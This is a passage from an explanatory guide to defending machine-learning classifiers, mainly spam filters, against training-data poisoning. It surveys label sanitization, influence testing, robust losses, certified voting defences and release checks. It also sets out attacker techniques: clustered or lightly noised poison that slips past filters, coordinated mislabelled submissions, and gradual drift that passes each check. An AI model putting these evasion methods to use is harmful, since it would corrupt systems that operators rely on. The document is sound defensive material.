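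Delaying the use of new data gives the operator time to suspend fraudulent accounts or get a second opinion on labels. How much the delay reduces accuracy depends on how fast the inputs change. Wang and Feizi trained classifiers to sort news headlines into categories. A classifier trained on the latest month of headlines got 59.00% of world news right, while one trained on the latest 12 months got only 25.56%. For travel headlines, the longer period gave better accuracy, at 62.26% against 52.30%. A spam filter's inputs probably change more like world news than like travel headlines.

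### Filtering out suspicious examples

Many filters remove outliers, such as an email labelled legitimate that looks unlike the others with that label. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, correct labels instead. If a large enough share of a training example's k nearest neighbours have the same label, their method gives the example that label.

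They tested this with linear classifiers on breast cancer data, handwritten 1s and 7s, and spam, using 100 training examples at a time. The attacker knew the classifier and all its training data, and chose each label to reverse by trying every remaining one, retraining the classifier each time, and keeping the most damaging change. Reversing 20% of the labels multiplied the error rate by 2.8 on the cancer data, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on the spam. On the cancer and spam data, relabelling brought the error rate back to about what it was without an attack. On the digits, the error rate remained slightly higher. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifiers slightly worse.

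In this test, Paudice and colleagues required only half of the neighbours to agree. With two classes, at least half always agree, so the method replaced every label with the majority label of its neighbours. This works when neighbours usually belong to the same class. But if the method uses ten neighbours, an attacker can defeat it by submitting eleven nearly identical inputs with the same wrong label. The ten nearest neighbours of each input are then the other ten, so the wrong labels survive. Paudice and colleagues leave it to future work to study attackers who coordinate their examples or try to avoid detection.

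Such filters easily catch confident label flips, like those that Shi and colleagues used, because an input far from the decision boundary usually has neighbours of its own class, so a reversed label stands out. A true correction of a confident mistake stands out for the same reason, so the filters can catch it too.

Suppose a spam filter labels 100,000 emails with 99.9% confidence, and that this confidence is accurate, so about 100 of the labels are wrong. If users report half of these mistakes and an attacker submits 100 false corrections, the operator receives 150 corrections that contradict confident labels, of which 50 are right. The operator can't tell which ones are right from the filter's scores, and often can't from the labels of neighbouring emails either. Rejecting all 150 keeps the filter's most confident mistakes, while accepting them all adds two wrong labels for every right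 one. Because confident mistakes are rare, a person can review all 150 emails, but this stops being practical if the attacker submits too many false corrections.

### Testing each example's effect

A different kind of filter, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures how an example affects the classifier. Nelson and colleagues proposed it in 2008. The operator trains one classifier on trusted data and another on the same data plus one new example, then rejects the example if the second classifier is clearly worse (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*).

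The trusted training set has to be small for this to work. In the earlier one-feature spam filter, if the training set has 100 ham emails, adding one email at 9 labelled "ham" moves the threshold by only 0.04 and raises the overall error rate by about 0.01 percentage points, or one email in 10,000. With only ten ham emails, the same poisoned email moves the threshold by 0.36 and raises the error rate by about 0.7 points, which the operator could detect on a test set of a few thousand emails. But an unusual legitimate email also has more influence on a small training set, so the operator may have to repeat the test on several samples.

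RONI must retrain the model at least once per candidate, and Paudice and colleagues note that methods of this kind scale poorly. It can miss examples that do harm only in combination. It may also miss targeted poisoning, because such attacks leave accuracy on the trusted data almost unchanged.

Koh and colleagues point out that an operator with enough trusted data could train on that alone, which would solve the problem. They say it is an open question whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without rejecting honest data that looks different. An attacker may also get correctly labelled poison into the trusted set if the people who compile it don't notice.

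### Poison designed to pass the filter

Koh and colleagues designed poison to get past five filters.

| What the filter removes | How the poison passes |
|---|---|
| Examples far from the average of their class | The attacker keeps within the permitted distance |
| Examples far from that average along the line between the two classes | The attacker keeps within the permitted distance |
| Examples that a classifier trained on all the data fits badly | The attacker steers training towards a classifier that fits the poison well |
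| Examples that don't follow the main patterns in the data | The attacker places many examples close together, so they form a pattern |
| Examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | The attacker places many examples close together |

An attacker can cluster poisoned examples with little loss of effect. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common linear classifiers and a fixed filter of a common type, copies of just two examples, one per class, can achieve any result that many different examples can. An operator could remove exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy to avoid this.

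They also found a faster way to compute the poison than the gradient search described earlier. The attacker first chooses a bad classifier that still fits the clean training data fairly well, then calculates which examples would make training produce it. On a spam dataset, this method reached a 17% error rate in 27 seconds, while their gradient search took 286 minutes.

In the main tests, the attacker added poison equal to 3% of the clean data, and the operator's filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. Koh and colleagues tested each filter separately and report the error rate under the one that worked best. Their strongest attack raised the error rate on the spam data from 3% to 24% by adding about 124 emails to 4,137 clean ones. On film reviews, the rate rose from 12% to 29%. Another version of the attack raised it from 1% to 8% on photographs of dogs and fish, but had almost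 no effect on handwritten 1s and 7s. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters, so a filter that stops known attacks may still fail against a new one. According to *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), common filters are easy to break because they assume that poison lies far from clean data.

These attackers knew the training data, the test data and the training method, all of which an attacker with a surrogate has to guess. Koh and colleagues tested some wrong guesses on the spam data. When the operator used a different loss function or trained for only one pass over the data, the poison still worked against four of the five filters. The filter that removes badly fitted examples reduced the damage considerably, so it may be the most useful against a surrogate attack.

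Stronger regularisation generally made the damage worse when the filter was based on distance from the class average. Koh and colleagues explain that a heavily regularised classifier can't fit the poison without fitting the clean data less well. But Demontis and colleagues, who used no filter, found that strongly regularised targets were harder to damage. An operator therefore can't rely on regularisation to limit the damage from poisoning.

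All these classifiers were linear, and the filters were automatic. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any sensible text, so a human reader might have noticed them.

### Limiting each example's pull

The operator can also choose a training loss that limits the influence of extreme examples. For example, the one-feature spam filter could use the median of each class instead of the mean. The median minimises the total absolute distance to the examples rather than the total squared distance, so distant examples affect it less. The table compares how far poisoned emails labelled "ham" move the threshold with each method, starting from 100 genuine ham emails.

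| Poisoned emails | Shift using means | Shift using medians |
|---|---|---|
| 10 at 9 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 10 at 3.2 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 50 at 3.2 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

When medians are used instead of means, an extreme email does no more harm than a moderate one, but 50 moderate emails still do nearly as much harm as they would with means. A robust loss therefore helps against a few extreme examples but much less against an attacker who can supply many ordinary-looking ones.

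An operator training a neural network can limit the size of the gradients. Other methods drop the examples that the current model fits worst and retrain. Paudice and colleagues note that one such method, designed for regression, requires an estimate of how many examples the attacker has poisoned, which an operator rarely knows. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that carefully chosen label flips can damage even classifiers trained to be robust.

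### Guarantees from voting

None of these methods guarantees a correct answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a guarantee, called a certificate, for individual predictions. The operator divides the training data into k separate parts, assigning each example by a fixed rule that depends only on that example. The operator then trains one sub-model on each part and returns the label with the most votes.

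Suppose 38 of 50 sub-models label an email "spam" and 12 label it "legitimate". Adding a poisoned example changes only one part of the data, so it can change at most one vote. Twelve poisoned examples could at worst make the vote 26 to 24, which is still "spam". A thirteenth could produce a tie, which the operator breaks by a fixed rule. The certificate is therefore 13 if the rule favours "spam" and 12 otherwise.

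Removing an example also counts as one change. Relabelling an example counts as two, because it is equivalent to removing one example and adding another. A certificate of 12 therefore covers 12 new examples but only six relabelled ones.

More sub-models allow larger certificates, up to k/2 for k sub-models, but each sub-model has less data to learn from. The table gives clean accuracy and the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%, meaning that half of the test images are guaranteed to get the right label whatever those changes are. In the "labels only" rows, the attacker can't add or alter inputs.

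| Images | Permitted changes | Sub-models | Clean accuracy | Changes at 50% certified accuracy | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Any | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 | 0.75% |
| Digits | Any | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 | 0.85% |
| Traffic signs | Any | 50 | 89.20% | 20 | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | Any | 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | Any | 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 50 | 90.89% | 25 | 0.05% |
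| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 1,000 | 89.02% | 392 | 0.78% |

The method works well on digits because a sub-model can learn a lot from 50 images. On CIFAR-10, even 1,000 images per sub-model are too few. The ensemble's clean accuracy is only 70%, compared with an average of 94% for the undefended models that Fenaux and colleagues tested. The labels-only version does much better because all its sub-models share features learned from all the unlabelled images. But its certificate assumes that the attacker can't choose the inputs, so it doesn't cover a correction button that accepts any text.

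Small services can't use this method effectively. The classifier that Shi and colleagues poisoned had 1,107 training tweets, which would give each of 50 sub-models only about 22. A certificate from 50 sub-models can cover at most 25 changes, fewer than the 100 wrong labels the attacker submitted.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger certificates by using each example in several sub-models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible when their sub-models need as few examples as possible to learn. Larger improvements would then have to come from learning algorithms that need less data rather than from better voting schemes.

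The certificates also cover backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this assumes the backdoor pattern doesn't cause misclassification without poisoning. In the malware experiments of Yang and colleagues, the pattern usually did so even without poisoning, which voting can't prevent.

### Certificates based on arrival times

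An attacker who can submit unlimited examples can exceed any limit on their number, so Wang and Feizi limit the attack by time instead. In their defence, the operator trains a new sub-model each month on that month's data alone, and classifies inputs by a vote of the latest 24 sub-models.

Suppose the sub-models vote 20 to 4 for "spam", and an attack began seven months ago. The attack can have affected only the latest seven sub-models. Even if it switched all seven votes from "spam" to "not spam", the result would still be "spam", by 13 to 11, no matter how many examples the attacker submitted. An attack that began eight months ago could produce a tie.

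Wang and Feizi simulated monthly retraining on news headlines from 2012 to 2017, with 41 categories. Retraining on the latest month alone gave an accuracy of 54.09%, and voting by an ensemble of sub-models lowered this only slightly. For what they call a sizable share of headlines, the ensemble's answer was certain to be correct even if an attack had begun 8 to 11 months earlier, or had lasted 6 to 9 months. The operator trains only one new sub-model a month, so the ensemble needs little extra training.

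This protection also slows learning from legitimate data. If all the older sub-models let through a new kind of spam, 12 or 13 new ones have to block it before the ensemble does, which takes about a year. Daily sub-models would reduce this to about two weeks, but the certificate would then cover only attacks that began days earlier. The method therefore suits tasks that change slowly better than it suits spam filtering.

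The certificate also requires reliable dates. An attacker can forge the date in a submitted file, so the operator should use the time they first received the file.

### Checks before release

Before releasing a retrained classifier, the operator can compare it with the old one on a trusted test set and on recent traffic. The test set shows whether the error rate has risen. Recent traffic has no trusted labels, but it shows how many answers have changed.

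A disagreement rate of 48%, as in the experiments of Shi and colleagues, would be obvious from 100 recent inputs. To measure how much disagreement retraining itself causes, the operator can also retrain on trusted data alone, with a new random start. If that classifier disagrees with the old one just as often, the outside data is probably not the main cause.

Detecting a smaller change in the error rate requires a larger test set. Suppose that, on 2,000 test inputs, the new classifier makes 40 mistakes that the old one didn't and corrects 20 that it did. The error rate has risen by one percentage point. If new mistakes and corrections were equally likely, the difference between their counts would have a standard deviation of √60, or about 7.7, so a difference of 20 would be unlikely to arise by chance. A rise of 0.2 points would be a difference of only four inputs, which could easily be chance.

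An attacker who shifts the classifier slightly in every round could pass each of these checks. If each release raised the error rate by 0.2 percentage points, 12 releases would raise it by 2.4 points, or 48 more mistakes on the test set. The operator should therefore also compare each new classifier with a fixed older version. If the two disagree on 150 of the test inputs, a net change of 48 mistakes is about four standard deviations from zero. A change that large warrants investigation, although the comparison can't show whether poisoning or ordinary adaptation to new traffic caused it.

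The operator should also check accuracy separately for each class. In the vehicle example described earlier, the poisoned classifier mislabelled nearly all trucks with little effect on overall accuracy. A test set of 2,000 vehicles with the same share of trucks would contain about 60 trucks, and a separate count of truck errors would clearly show if 57 of them were mislabelled.

A single targeted error will usually pass all these checks, because the test set is unlikely to include the attacker's chosen input. The operator can add likely targets to the test set, such as known malware, but this detects errors only on the inputs the operator thought to include.

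### Going back

An operator who discovers poisoning after release can restore an older classifier if they have kept one. But the poison is still in the training data and will take effect again at the next retraining unless the operator also removes the attacker's examples. This is much easier with records of who supplied what and when. Wang and Feizi point to methods for tracing the examples responsible after an attack has succeeded.

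Repairing a poisoned classifier takes less work if it consists of sub-models that were each trained on one month's data. If an attack lasted two months, the operator can drop two of the 24 sub-models and keep the rest. An operator with a single classifier has to retrain it on the cleaned data. Until that is done, the operator has to use a version from before the attack, which lacks everything the classifier has learned since, including how to recognise newer spam or malware.
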